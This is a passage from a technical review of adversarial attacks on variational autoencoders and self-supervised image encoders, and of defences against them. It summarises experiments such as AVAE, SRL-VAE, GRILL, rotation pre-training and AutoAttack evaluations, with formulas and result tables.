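where $J$ is the Jacobian of the mean μ at $x^r$. The best δ is then the direction that the encoder stretches most, and the mean moves by the Jacobian norm times the budget. The approximation ignores changes in σ. In principle it has a single solution, up to sign, but Kuzina and colleagues obtained different perturbations from different starting points. Either several directions were nearly tied or the search had not converged.

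The targeted attack goes back to Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. They first tried to bring the output close to the target picture, which only blurred the reconstruction. They then attacked the code:

$$\min_\delta\; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\|\delta\|$$

Here $z_a$ and $z_t$ are the codes of the perturbed image and the target. The difference Δ is a KL divergence for a VAE and an ℓ2 distance for a plain autoencoder. The experiment compared the length of the perturbation with the distance between the reconstruction and the target, using 100 values of $C$ for each of 25 pairs of images.

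The perturbation had to grow almost linearly as the attack moved closer to the target, until the two codes matched and the curve flattened. VAEs were slightly more robust than deterministic autoencoders, and models of MNIST were much more robust than models of SVHN.

Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers, but their attack on autoencoders had to make the whole reconstructed image match a target, while an attack on a classifier only has to make one class overtake another. When they plotted the log-odds of the target class instead of its probability, classifiers showed the same proportional trade-off as autoencoders. A linear probe on a VAE's code would again change class suddenly, so the result does not suggest that VAE features are hard to misclassify.

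Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, described a setting where such an attack would matter. A sender and a receiver share a VAE and exchange only codes to save bandwidth. The attacker gives the sender a harmless-looking picture, and the receiver's decoder reconstructs a different picture from its code.

"Adversarial examples for generative models" compared three targets for the attack: a classifier trained on the codes, the reconstructed image, and the code itself. Its main results are for a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder is also trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. On MNIST, the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbations was 3.36 for attacks on the classifier, 3.68 for the reconstruction and 2.96 for the code. These are large for MNIST, but random noise of the same size hardly changed the reconstructions.

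The attack on the classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%, and every prediction was the digit the attacker wanted, yet many of the codes did not decode into that digit. A classifier and a decoder can therefore respond differently to the same code, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a probe on that code will give the right class.

Kos and colleagues had more success than Tabacof and colleagues at attacking the output. On MNIST, their output attack worked about as well as attacking the code, but on SVHN it produced only about 5 convincing zeros in 100 reconstructions, compared with about 85 for attacking the code.

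In most experiments, they decoded the mean μ instead of sampling the code as usual. When they did sample it, the reconstructions changed little and the attack generally still worked, because the noise does not limit how far an attack can move μ.

### More weight on the KL term

A β-VAE multiplies the KL term of the evidence lower bound by a constant β. A larger β pulls every image's distribution closer to the prior, so the distributions of different images overlap more. Several researchers have expected this to make the model more robust but its reconstructions worse.

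Kuzina and colleagues trained such models on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, with β from 0.5 to 10. The average KL term fell from 22.5 to 3.9 as β increased. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was lowest at β = 1 (233.9) and rose to 250.6 at β = 10.

At larger β, robustness improved by one measure, SKL, in that the attack shifted the code distribution less. But the reconstructions still looked more like the target than like the original, and the perturbed inputs remained just as close to the clean ones.

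The problem is probably scale, as with the Jacobian norm. If a larger β brings the codes of all images closer together, a smaller movement of the code can reach the target and do the same damage.

Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, examined the decoder separately. Their attacker perturbs the code after the encoder has produced it. With $z^0$ for the original code, $g$ for the decoder and $D$ for a measure of difference between images, the untargeted form is

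$$z^* = \arg\max_{\|z - z^0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D\big(g(z),\, g(z^0)\big)$$

They solve this with PGD. They score a model by the area between its curve of image quality against ε and a fixed limit, so a larger area means a more robust decoder.

One of their experiments used the β-TCVAE, which puts the extra weight on a single part of the KL term, the total correlation. Let $q(z)$ be the average of $q(z|x)$ over the data. Then

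$$\mathrm{TC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

This is zero when the coordinates of the code are independent. On MNIST, raising β from 1 to 50 reduced the robustness score by 14% when Lu and Chen measured quality with LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, and by 12% when they used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. A third quality measure gave no steady trend.

These results fit those of Kuzina and colleagues. A small perturbation of the image reaches the reconstruction through the product of two Jacobians:

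$$g(f(x+\delta)) - g(f(x)) \approx J_g\, J_f\, \delta$$

A larger β seems to reduce the encoder's Jacobian $J_f$ and increase the decoder's Jacobian $J_g$, since the decoder must produce the same variety of images from a smaller range of codes. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments used different models and datasets. The robustness of a classifier on the code depends on the encoder and the distance between classes, and neither experiment measured that distance.

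### Random or deterministic codes

Lu and Chen also compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders that had the same layers and the same kind of regularisation. The deterministic decoders were slightly more robust on all three datasets, but the gap almost vanished as the latent codes grew longer. By the LPIPS score for one pair of models, the gap was about 14% on MNIST (10 latent dimensions), 3% on Fashion MNIST (30 dimensions) and 0.3% on the celebrity faces of CelebA (128 dimensions).

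This is surprising, because a decoder trained on noisy codes should tolerate shifts in the code better. The reason may be that the comparison left out the ordinary VAE and used two variants that replace the KL term with a statistical test of whether the codes follow the prior. This test constrains the codes of a batch as a whole, so an encoder may be able to pass it while adding very little noise to the code for each image. The VAEs in the comparison might therefore have been almost deterministic.

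Tabacof and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they attacked the input image, but the difference was again small. The two experiments therefore give little reason to prefer either random or deterministic codes for robustness.

### Several layers of latent variables

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables. The top layers influence the overall composition of an image, and the lower layers fill in detail. These models reconstruct images better than single-layer VAEs, so they are natural candidates for achieving robustness without a loss of quality.

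Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, found that penalising the total correlation made single-layer VAEs more robust but somewhat reduced their quality. Applying the same penalty directly to a hierarchical model did not make it more robust. They then rewrote the evidence lower bound to make the top layer's total correlation a separate term, and gave that term extra weight. The resulting model, which they call a Seatbelt-VAE, reduces to the β-TCVAE when it has only one layer.

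Hierarchy alone does not seem to make VAEs more robust. According to Kuzina and colleagues, the same work found no gain from plain hierarchical VAEs with up to five layers. They themselves tested NVAE, a much larger hierarchical VAE, using a published model trained on CelebA faces. They attacked only the top few latent layers, assuming that the lower ones hold details of little use to the attacker.

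The table gives the average similarity between pairs of images, on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful attack has high values in the second and last columns and a low value in the third.

| Top layers attacked | Adversarial and original input | Their two reconstructions | Reconstructions of adversarial and target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
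| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With two layers, the perturbed face looked almost identical to the original, but its reconstruction took on the target's pose, hairstyle and smile. The experiment used only 45 pairs of faces, but the effect was large. NVAE has no total-correlation penalty, so the experiment does not test the Seatbelt-VAE.

Kuzina and colleagues also computed an anomaly score from a modified lower bound, and the adversarial faces always scored as more anomalous than real ones. MagNet's detectors separated adversarial from clean images in a similar way until Carlini and Wagner included the detectors in their attack. An attacker could probably do the same with the anomaly score.

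### Why the ordinary objective gives no guarantee

Over a whole dataset, maximising the evidence lower bound is equivalent to minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(x)\,q(z|x)\;\big\|\;p(x|z)\,p(z)\big)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the distribution that puts equal weight on each training image and none on anything else. The encoder's output for any other image never enters the objective, so even a perfect minimum places no constraint on it.

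The corner pixel of an MNIST digit is always black, with value 0. An encoder could therefore multiply that pixel by 100 and add the result to a coordinate of the code without changing its training loss. An attacker who brightens the pixel by 0.1 would then move that coordinate by 10. Training rarely produces weights this extreme, but the objective does not prevent them.

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that when an ordinary VAE decodes a code into an image, its encoder doesn't necessarily return that image to roughly the same code. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image from colour MNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, the result drifted away from the starting image.

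A linear model shows where the drift comes from. Let the decoder be $g(z) = Wz$, with no noise. The matching encoder is $(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$, and encoding followed by decoding multiplies the image by

$$P = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$$

This matrix is a projection, so $P^2 = P$. The first round may change an image, but later rounds do not. If the encoder has an error, given by some matrix Δ, the product is generally no longer a projection, and the image can move further with each round.

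Cemgil and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that an encoder equal to the exact posterior (the true distribution of codes given an image) would tend to be robust if the decoder modelled the data well. Starting from this assumption, they look for an extra condition that brings the encoder closer to the exact posterior.

### Encoding the decoder's own images

Their method, the autoencoding VAE or AVAE, adds a second round of encoding to each training step:

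1. The encoder maps a training image $x$ to a code $z$.
2. The decoder produces an image $\tilde x$ from $z$.
3. The encoder maps $\tilde x$ to a second code $z'$.
4. An extra term in the loss penalises the distance between $z'$ and $z$.

The penalty comes from a model in which the two codes have correlation ρ. Given $z$, the second code then follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so the penalty is, up to a constant,

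$$-\log p_\rho(z'|z) = \frac{\|z' - \rho z\|_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

At ρ = 0.975, the value in their main experiments, the squared distance has a weight of about 10. Another term rewards the encoder for keeping some spread in $z'$. The new terms don't affect the decoder, so the model of the data is still that of an ordinary VAE. Cemgil and colleagues also show that the ordinary objective has the same value for every ρ, so it doesn't reward consistency.

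Their main comparison is with the Smooth Encoder, their earlier method, which attacks images during training and teaches the encoder to give each attacked image a code similar to the original's. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the digit task of colour MNIST, without an attack and under PGD at two ℓ∞ budgets.

| Encoder | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 |
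| Smooth Encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 |
| Smooth Encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 |
| AVAE applied after ordinary training | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 |

On this dataset, the features of an ordinary VAE had almost no robustness at ε = 0.1 (first row). AVAE raised accuracy to 88.1% without using attacks during training. Its accuracy also fell more gradually as the attack budget grew than that of the Smooth Encoder trained at ε = 0.1, which failed almost completely at budgets above 0.1.

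The version in the last row uses no real images in its second stage. It freezes the decoder of a trained VAE and trains the encoder only on images that the decoder generates.

On CelebA, AVAE's robustness varied widely across the face attributes that the probes predicted. At ε = 0.1, an ordinary VAE's accuracy was about zero. AVAE's accuracy was 85.2% for baldness, 91.5% for a moustache, 78.4% for a necklace and 68.9% for eyeglasses, but only 3.6% for smiling and 7.3% for lipstick.

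The difference probably reflects how common each attribute is. Only about 2% of CelebA faces are bald and about 4% have a moustache, so a classifier that always predicts "no" would be about 98% and 96% accurate, respectively, and no perturbation could fool it. AVAE's clean accuracy on these tasks was almost the same, at 97.9% and 96.1%. Almost half of the faces are smiling and almost half wear lipstick, so the probe has to use the features on those tasks, and AVAE failed on both. The CelebA experiment is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than the colour MNIST experiment.

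AVAE also made the decoder somewhat worse. On colour MNIST, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones, rose from 12.44 to 15.46. Cemgil and colleagues think the extra constraint on the encoder may be responsible.

They state that the method gives no formal guarantee, and the corner pixel shows why. If the decoder always makes the corner black, encoding its images doesn't constrain how the encoder handles a bright corner, except through any noise that sampling adds. The robustness on colour MNIST must come from the images that the decoder does generate, and this robustness would be worth testing with attacks other than PGD.

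### A bound for any later task

*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* again uses an attack during training, to compute a worst-case KL penalty. The benefit is a proof that this penalty bounds the adversarial loss on any later classification task.

Suppose the classifier's loss never exceeds $M$, and write $R$ for the average over images of the worst-case divergence $\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x'))$. Then

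$$\text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \frac{M}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{R}$$

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions have divergence $\mathrm{KL}$, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The average of a loss between 0 and $M$ therefore differs by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ between them. Since $R$ involves neither labels nor the classifier, training can reduce it before anyone has chosen a task.

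For example, adjusting the classifier so that every class gets a probability of at least 0.05 makes $M$ equal 3. If $R$ is 0.02, an attack can then add at most 0.3 to the loss. If $R$ is 2, the bound allows an extra 3, which is no better than the limit $M$, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is very small.

Latent noise has a different role here than in an ordinary VAE, because the bound applies to predictions averaged over random draws of the code. Wider noise makes the code distributions of neighbouring images overlap more. Rescaling the whole code, including its noise, doesn't lower the penalty, because the divergence measures distances relative to the noise. Increasing the noise alone does lower it, but the classifier then has more trouble separating the classes, and the clean loss rises.

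A similar trade-off appears between classes. If a 4 and a 9 are more than ε but less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The penalty therefore pulls both their codes towards that image's code, and the classifier may no longer distinguish the two digits.

On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a VAE with this penalty kept 98.0% accuracy under attack. An autoencoder with a penalty on changes in its reconstruction kept 96.6%, and adversarial training with labels kept 98.5%. The budget is small for MNIST, where 0.3 is usual. The VAE's own KL term had zero weight, so the model was a noisy autoencoder and the prior did not contribute to its robustness.

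Generating photographs with a VAE was too difficult, so the experiments on photographs used SimCLR, a contrastive method, with a random code. The table gives CIFAR-10 results. RoCL applies adversarial training to the contrastive loss, and TRADES is supervised adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. With 1,000 labels, the supervised methods trained only on those labelled images, while the label-free encoders still used the whole training set.

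| Training | Clean, all labels | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Clean, 1,000 labels | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% | 50.03% | 15.26% |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.55% | 48.32% | 15.92% |
| SimCLR | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.15% | 82.15% | 0.55% |
| RoCL | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% | 76.49% | 34.44% |
| SimCLR with the KL penalty | 82.31% | 42.56% | 14.29% | 74.82% | 37.56% |

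SimCLR trained without attacks was not robust at all. When training included attacks, the encoders trained without labels were nearly as robust as the supervised ones if all labels were available. They were far more robust if labels were scarce, because they could also learn from the unlabeled images.

On CIFAR-100, the penalised encoder had the highest robust accuracy even with all labels: 24.82%, compared with 22.00% for RoCL and 19.46% for supervised adversarial training. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 2/255, its robust accuracy was 25.69%, compared with 23.19% for RoCL, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower. These figures all come from PGD, the attack also used in training, so stronger attacks might well reduce them.

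### Limiting both halves of the model

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* applies a Lipschitz constraint to both the encoder and the decoder, which gives a robustness guarantee for the reconstruction. The constraint holds for every image, whereas the penalty in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* covers perturbations of the training images.

The reasoning is short if every image has the same noise σ. Let the encoder's mean have Lipschitz constant $a$ and the decoder constant $b$. Encode $x$ with a noise draw ξ and $x+\delta$ with a separate draw ξ′. The two codes differ by at most $a\|\delta\|_2 + \sigma\|\xi - \xi'\|_2$, so the reconstructions satisfy

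$$\|\hat x - \hat x'\|_2 \;\le\; b\,\big(a\|\delta\|_2 + \sigma\|\xi - \xi'\|_2\big)$$

The second term is random and remains even when δ is zero. With ten latent dimensions, $\|\xi - \xi'\|_2$ is typically about 4.5. A certificate for a VAE must therefore be probabilistic, and it requires a bound on σ as well as on $a$ and $b$.

The experiments used ten latent dimensions and networks of three fully connected layers. They measured a margin, the perturbation size up to which the reconstruction stays within a distance $r$ of the unperturbed input's reconstruction with the required probability. The constrained models had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every Lipschitz constant tried, and the margins were larger for smaller constants.

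A larger margin is not always better, since a decoder that outputs the same blurred digit for every input would have an unlimited margin. The margins also don't guarantee the robustness of a classifier that takes the code as input. That guarantee would also require a known distance between the classes, as in the nearest-neighbour certificate.

### Adversarial training for an image generator

Most of these experiments used small images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to the VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The generator produces a code by removing noise step by step, and the VAE's decoder turns the code into a picture. The encoder is used when someone edits an existing picture or trains the generator further.

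Their method, SRL-VAE, changes only the encoder. An attack first finds a perturbed image $x'$ within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 whose reconstruction is as far as possible from the clean image $x$. Training then minimises

$$\|g(f(x')) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(g(f(x')),\, x\big) + \alpha\,\Big(\|\mu - \mu_0\|_2^2 + \|\log\sigma^2 - \log\sigma_0^2\|_2^2\Big)$$

where μ and σ describe the new encoder's output for the clean image, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the original encoder's. The last term keeps the codes of clean images close to the old ones, so that the frozen decoder and the generator still understand them. Training took 5,000 steps on a set of 100,000 images.

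Lee and colleagues tested the encoder on images protected by PhotoGuard, MIST and Glaze. These tools add small perturbations meant to stop image generators from editing a picture or copying an artist's style. The researchers used Fréchet Inception Distance to compare edits of the protected images with edits of the same images without protection. A lower distance means the protection had less effect.

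| Protection | Original encoder | SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| MIST | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

The new encoder removed much of the protection, so in this setting robustness helps people edit images that others wanted to protect. The encoder also resisted Nightshade, which poisons training images so that a generator draws, for example, a car when asked for a cake. It did so even at a perturbation budget of 15/255, almost twice the one used in training.

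These tests may overstate the robustness of SRL-VAE, because the tools were built to disrupt existing generators. If the perturbations were computed against the original encoder, the results show only that they transfer poorly to the new one. An attack that uses the gradients of SRL-VAE itself would be a harder and more informative test.

Reconstruction of clean images improved on most measures, which is unusual for adversarial training. On ImageNet, the peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 23.53 to 24.48 and the Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 3.71 to 3.09, although LPIPS worsened slightly. The baseline is the original encoder rather than one trained for another 5,000 steps on clean images, so some of the gain may come from the extra training or the different loss.

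The weight α trades robustness against the realism of clean reconstructions. On images protected by PhotoGuard, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered the distance from 75.9 to 19.9, compared with 109.5 for the original encoder. Removing the term made clean reconstructions much less realistic, raising the distance on a second photograph collection, COCO, from 7.92 to 15.46. Lee and colleagues chose α = 0.01 as a compromise. Their work shows that label-free adversarial training can scale to a large encoder, but they did not test a classifier on the codes, so it does not show how well the features would resist misclassification.

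### Were the attacks strong enough?

Ramanaik and colleagues tested whether vanishing gradients had made some deep autoencoders look robust. The gradients vanish in ill-conditioned layers, which stretch some directions far more than others.

Their attack, GRILL, also uses the features inside the network. Let $D_k$ be the distance between the clean and perturbed features after layer $k$, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the distance between the two reconstructions. The attack maximises their product, $D_{\text{out}} \sum_k D_k$, whose gradient is

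$$\Big(\sum_k D_k\Big)\nabla D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{out}} \sum_k \nabla D_k$$

If the gradient of the reconstruction distance nearly vanishes, the second term still gives the attack a direction, because the early features are computed before the layers that cause the problem. The factor $D_{\text{out}}$ keeps the search focused on damaging the reconstruction. When Ramanaik and colleagues dropped this factor and just summed the layer distances, the attack was weaker.

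The table compares the reconstruction damage from single perturbations, each designed to work on many images at once, with the damage from the best existing attack. The second column gives results for ordinary models. The third gives results for models with a defence that moves the code towards more probable regions before decoding, and the attack took this defence into account.

| Model | Extra damage, no defence | Extra damage, with defence |
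|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | about none | up to 78% |
| VAE with total-correlation penalty | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| NVAE | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE, with a diffusion decoder | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |

NVAE has ill-conditioned layers throughout, DiffAE has one severely ill-conditioned layer at the end of its encoder, and the β-VAE has only mildly ill-conditioned layers. The results without a defence therefore mostly fit the explanation. The model with the total-correlation penalty does not fit, because GRILL still did more damage even though that model's layers are also only mildly ill-conditioned.

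Gradient size is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Ramanaik and colleagues ran all the attacks with Adam. This optimiser rescales each gradient by the size of recent ones, so small gradients alone would hardly slow it down. More likely, ill-conditioned layers make particular directions hard for the attacks to find, including some that do damage only after a step of finite size.

These results give little reason to think that weak gradients alone made the small VAEs in the early experiments look robust. The early attacks usually succeeded, and GRILL gave no improvement on the undefended β-VAE. Robustness estimates need larger corrections for deep hierarchical models and for defences that act on the code. Ramanaik and colleagues measured damage to reconstructions and did not test AVAE or SRL-VAE, so the evidence for the robustness of those two encoders still comes from the attacks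 in the original papers.

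## Rotation prediction as pre-training and as an added task

Researchers have mostly used rotation prediction to support adversarial training on labelled images, either as a first stage, called pre-training, or as a second task for the same network. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by about three to six percentage points over ordinary adversarial training in the most favourable experiments, but by only about one point over a stronger method. When the last stage of training updated the whole network on clean images only, robust accuracy was zero.

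### Does orientation reward shape?

Rotation features contain a lot of information about objects. Gidaris and colleagues reached 91.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training three convolutional layers with labels on top of the frozen features. The same classifier on frozen random layers reached 72.50%, so rotation training added almost 19 points. On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached at most 38.7% on rotation features, compared with 50.5% on features learned with labels in the same small network. With fewer than 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images per class, the rotation features gave better accuracy than a network trained only on the labelled images.

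Gidaris and colleagues did not attack any of these networks. The argument that rotation prediction might help against attacks comes from *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019). Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they look much the same upside down. To predict the orientation, a network has to use the positions of the legs and head. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can alter fine texture but cannot move a leg, so a network that relies on shape should be harder to fool.

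Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not measure how much their networks use shape. Photographs also contain simpler clues to orientation, such as a bright sky at the top. On MNIST, a rotation network probably relied on clues that had little to do with the digit. Gidaris and colleagues found that their network focused on eyes, noses, tails and heads, but a network trained with labels focused on roughly the same regions, so this does not show that rotation training makes a network rely more on shape.

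Tests on ordinary image damage such as noise, blur and snow give some indirect support, though random damage is a much easier test than an attack. When Hendrycks and colleagues added rotation prediction to normal training with labels, average accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for Gaussian noise and fell slightly for JPEG compression. Rotating the training images without training the network to predict the rotation lowered the average to 63.7%, so the gain came from the prediction task and not from seeing rotated images.

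### A second task during adversarial training

For the adversarial experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-2 Wide ResNet, a 40-layer network with twice the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10. They added a second output layer, the rotation head, which receives the same final feature vector as the classification layer and predicts one of four rotations. Let $x'$ be an image perturbed by PGD, $F$ the classifier and $L_{rot}$ the usual rotation loss, averaged over all four rotations of the image. Training minimises

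$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, F(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{rot}(x')$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and $y$ is the class label. Each perturbed image therefore supplies one classification example and four rotation examples. During training, the ten-step attack tries to increase both losses. At test time it increases only the classification loss, because the attacker wants to change the class.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, adding the rotation task to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. A network trained normally had 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. The gap between the two adversarially trained networks widened as the budget grew, and the one with the rotation task kept the same accuracy under perturbations up to 11% larger.

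In this experiment, the network used the label of every training image, and the rotation loss was added to adversarial training. The result shows that a label-free task can improve robust features learned mainly from labels, but it does not show that features learned without labels are robust.

The gain was much smaller, 1.22 points, when rotation prediction was added to TRADES, a stronger variant of adversarial training. The combination was 7.79 points better than ordinary adversarial training, so TRADES alone must have gained about 6.6 points. If the two methods improved robustness independently, the total gain would have been about 12 points, so they probably correct much of the same weakness.

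Hendrycks and colleagues tested for gradient masking in two ways. Accuracy was the same after 100 steps of PGD as after 20, so more steps of the same attack would probably not have lowered it. They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. They reported no sign that it reduced the rotation model's accuracy more than that of a model with ordinary adversarial training, though they gave no figures. Neither test rules out a stronger attack that uses a different loss.

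### Pre-training on rotations, tiles and missing patches

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, first trained a network without labels on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it with labels on the same dataset. They compared rotation prediction with two other pretext tasks. In the jigsaw task, the network receives an image cut into shuffled tiles and predicts how they were rearranged. In Selfie, it receives an image with patches missing and predicts which patch fills each gap.

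Pre-training used either clean images or images perturbed to increase the pretext loss. The fine-tuned network was a ResNet-50 whose first three blocks came from pre-training and whose other weights started out random. Fine-tuning changed either all the weights or only those outside the three pre-trained blocks. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, and it gives clean accuracy only for rotation.

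| Pre-training | Fine-tuning with labels | Rotation, clean | Rotation, robust | Selfie, robust | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all weights | 84.72% | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Clean | Ordinary, all weights | 95.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clean | Adversarial, all weights | 86.66% | 50.95% | 50.42% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, all weights | 94.79% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
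| Adversarial | Adversarial, all weights | 85.66% | 50.40% | 51.05% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, first blocks frozen | 86.83% | 18.22% | 6.30% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, first blocks frozen | 82.32% | 45.10% | 37.65% | 32.59% |

Pre-training followed by adversarial fine-tuning gained between two and four points over adversarial training from scratch. Attacks during pre-training made little difference to this gain. Averaged over the three tasks, robust accuracy was 50.8% after clean pre-training and 50.4% after adversarial pre-training. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attacks in rotation pre-training with random noise, the fine-tuned network reached 51.25%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a better starting point, whether or not it is robust.

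Fine-tuning on clean images removed all the robustness, even after adversarial pre-training. Training with the clean classification loss can bring back non-robust features because that loss does not reward an encoder for staying robust, so the labels themselves are not necessarily the cause.

The best evidence about the label-free features themselves comes from freezing the rotation blocks. Adversarial training of the remaining layers then reached 45.10%, only about two points below the network trained adversarially from start to finish. Rotation did much better in this test than Selfie or jigsaw. So early features learned from rotations can support a robust classifier, provided that both stages use perturbed images. The remaining layers still learned from labels, though. Chen and colleagues report no matching result for frozen blocks trained on clean images, so it is unclear how much of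 the 45.10% depends on attacks during pre-training.

Pre-training also shortened the training needed for the later task. The selected rotation networks had trained for 45 or 46 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 99 for the network trained from scratch. These counts exclude pre-training, so they show a reduction in total training only when several later tasks share one pre-trained network.

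Adversarial pre-training on rotations gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy than the joint training of Hendrycks and colleagues, but 0.74 points less accuracy under PGD. It was also 1.03 to 6.53 points more accurate against each of the twelve attacks that neither method had used in training. Neither way of using rotation is clearly better on this evidence.

Chen and colleagues got their best-known result, 86.04% clean and 54.64% robust accuracy, by averaging the predictions of three networks, one for each pretext task. Averaging helped because the networks had partly different weaknesses. For example, PGD perturbations computed for the Selfie network fooled it on 48.95% of images, but fooled the rotation network on only 38.92%. The main results do not include an average of three networks trained from scratch, which might also have different weaknesses. Self-supervision may therefore explain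 little of the increase from 51.05% for the best single network to 54.64% for the average.

Chen and colleagues also tried to get this variety within one network. They trained it on all three tasks at once, with a loss term that pushed the tasks' input gradients to be at right angles to each other. After fine-tuning, the network reached 52.22% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell to 83.00%.

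### What remained under AutoAttack

All of these figures come from PGD on the usual classification loss. This attack can miss adversarial perturbations even after many steps. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the loss can be so small that it rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction.

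Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ the three highest scores. The loss, which the attack maximises, is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

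If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With scores of 50, 30 and 10, it is still −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other using a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square, needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The paper tested AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 points.

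*AutoAttack*, the public page for Croce and Hein's (2020) code, lists the three-network average of Chen and colleagues. Its robust accuracy fell from 54.64% to 51.56% under AutoAttack. A loss of three points is common for adversarially trained networks and is no sign of serious gradient masking. But the same list includes a single ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues with 49.25% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and slightly higher clean accuracy, 87.03%. The three pre-trained networks together lead this one ordinary network by only 2.3 points, though the comparison is rough because the two teams trained their networks differently. A larger TRADES network scored 53.08% at a budget of 0.031, almost the same as 8/255.

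The list does not include the rotation model of Hendrycks and colleagues, so that model's 50.4% is still a PGD figure. The entry with the same first author and year is for a different paper. Croce and Hein later stopped updating the list in favour of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

### When the added task lowers robustness

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, varied how the rotation task enters adversarial training. In their main experiments, a ResNet-18 classifies one copy of each batch of CIFAR-10 images and predicts the rotation of another copy. They compared three versions with ordinary adversarial training:

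1. The attack perturbs only the images for classification, so the network predicts rotations on clean images.
2. The attack perturbs both copies but uses only the classification loss.
3. The attack perturbs both copies and uses both losses.

All the networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives their accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at several test budgets.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
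|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.46% | 66.98% | 44.69% | 34.60% |
| Rotation on clean images | 86.59% | 68.71% | 44.51% | 33.89% |
| Rotation on perturbed images, attack uses one loss | 86.24% | 68.96% | 45.77% | 35.54% |
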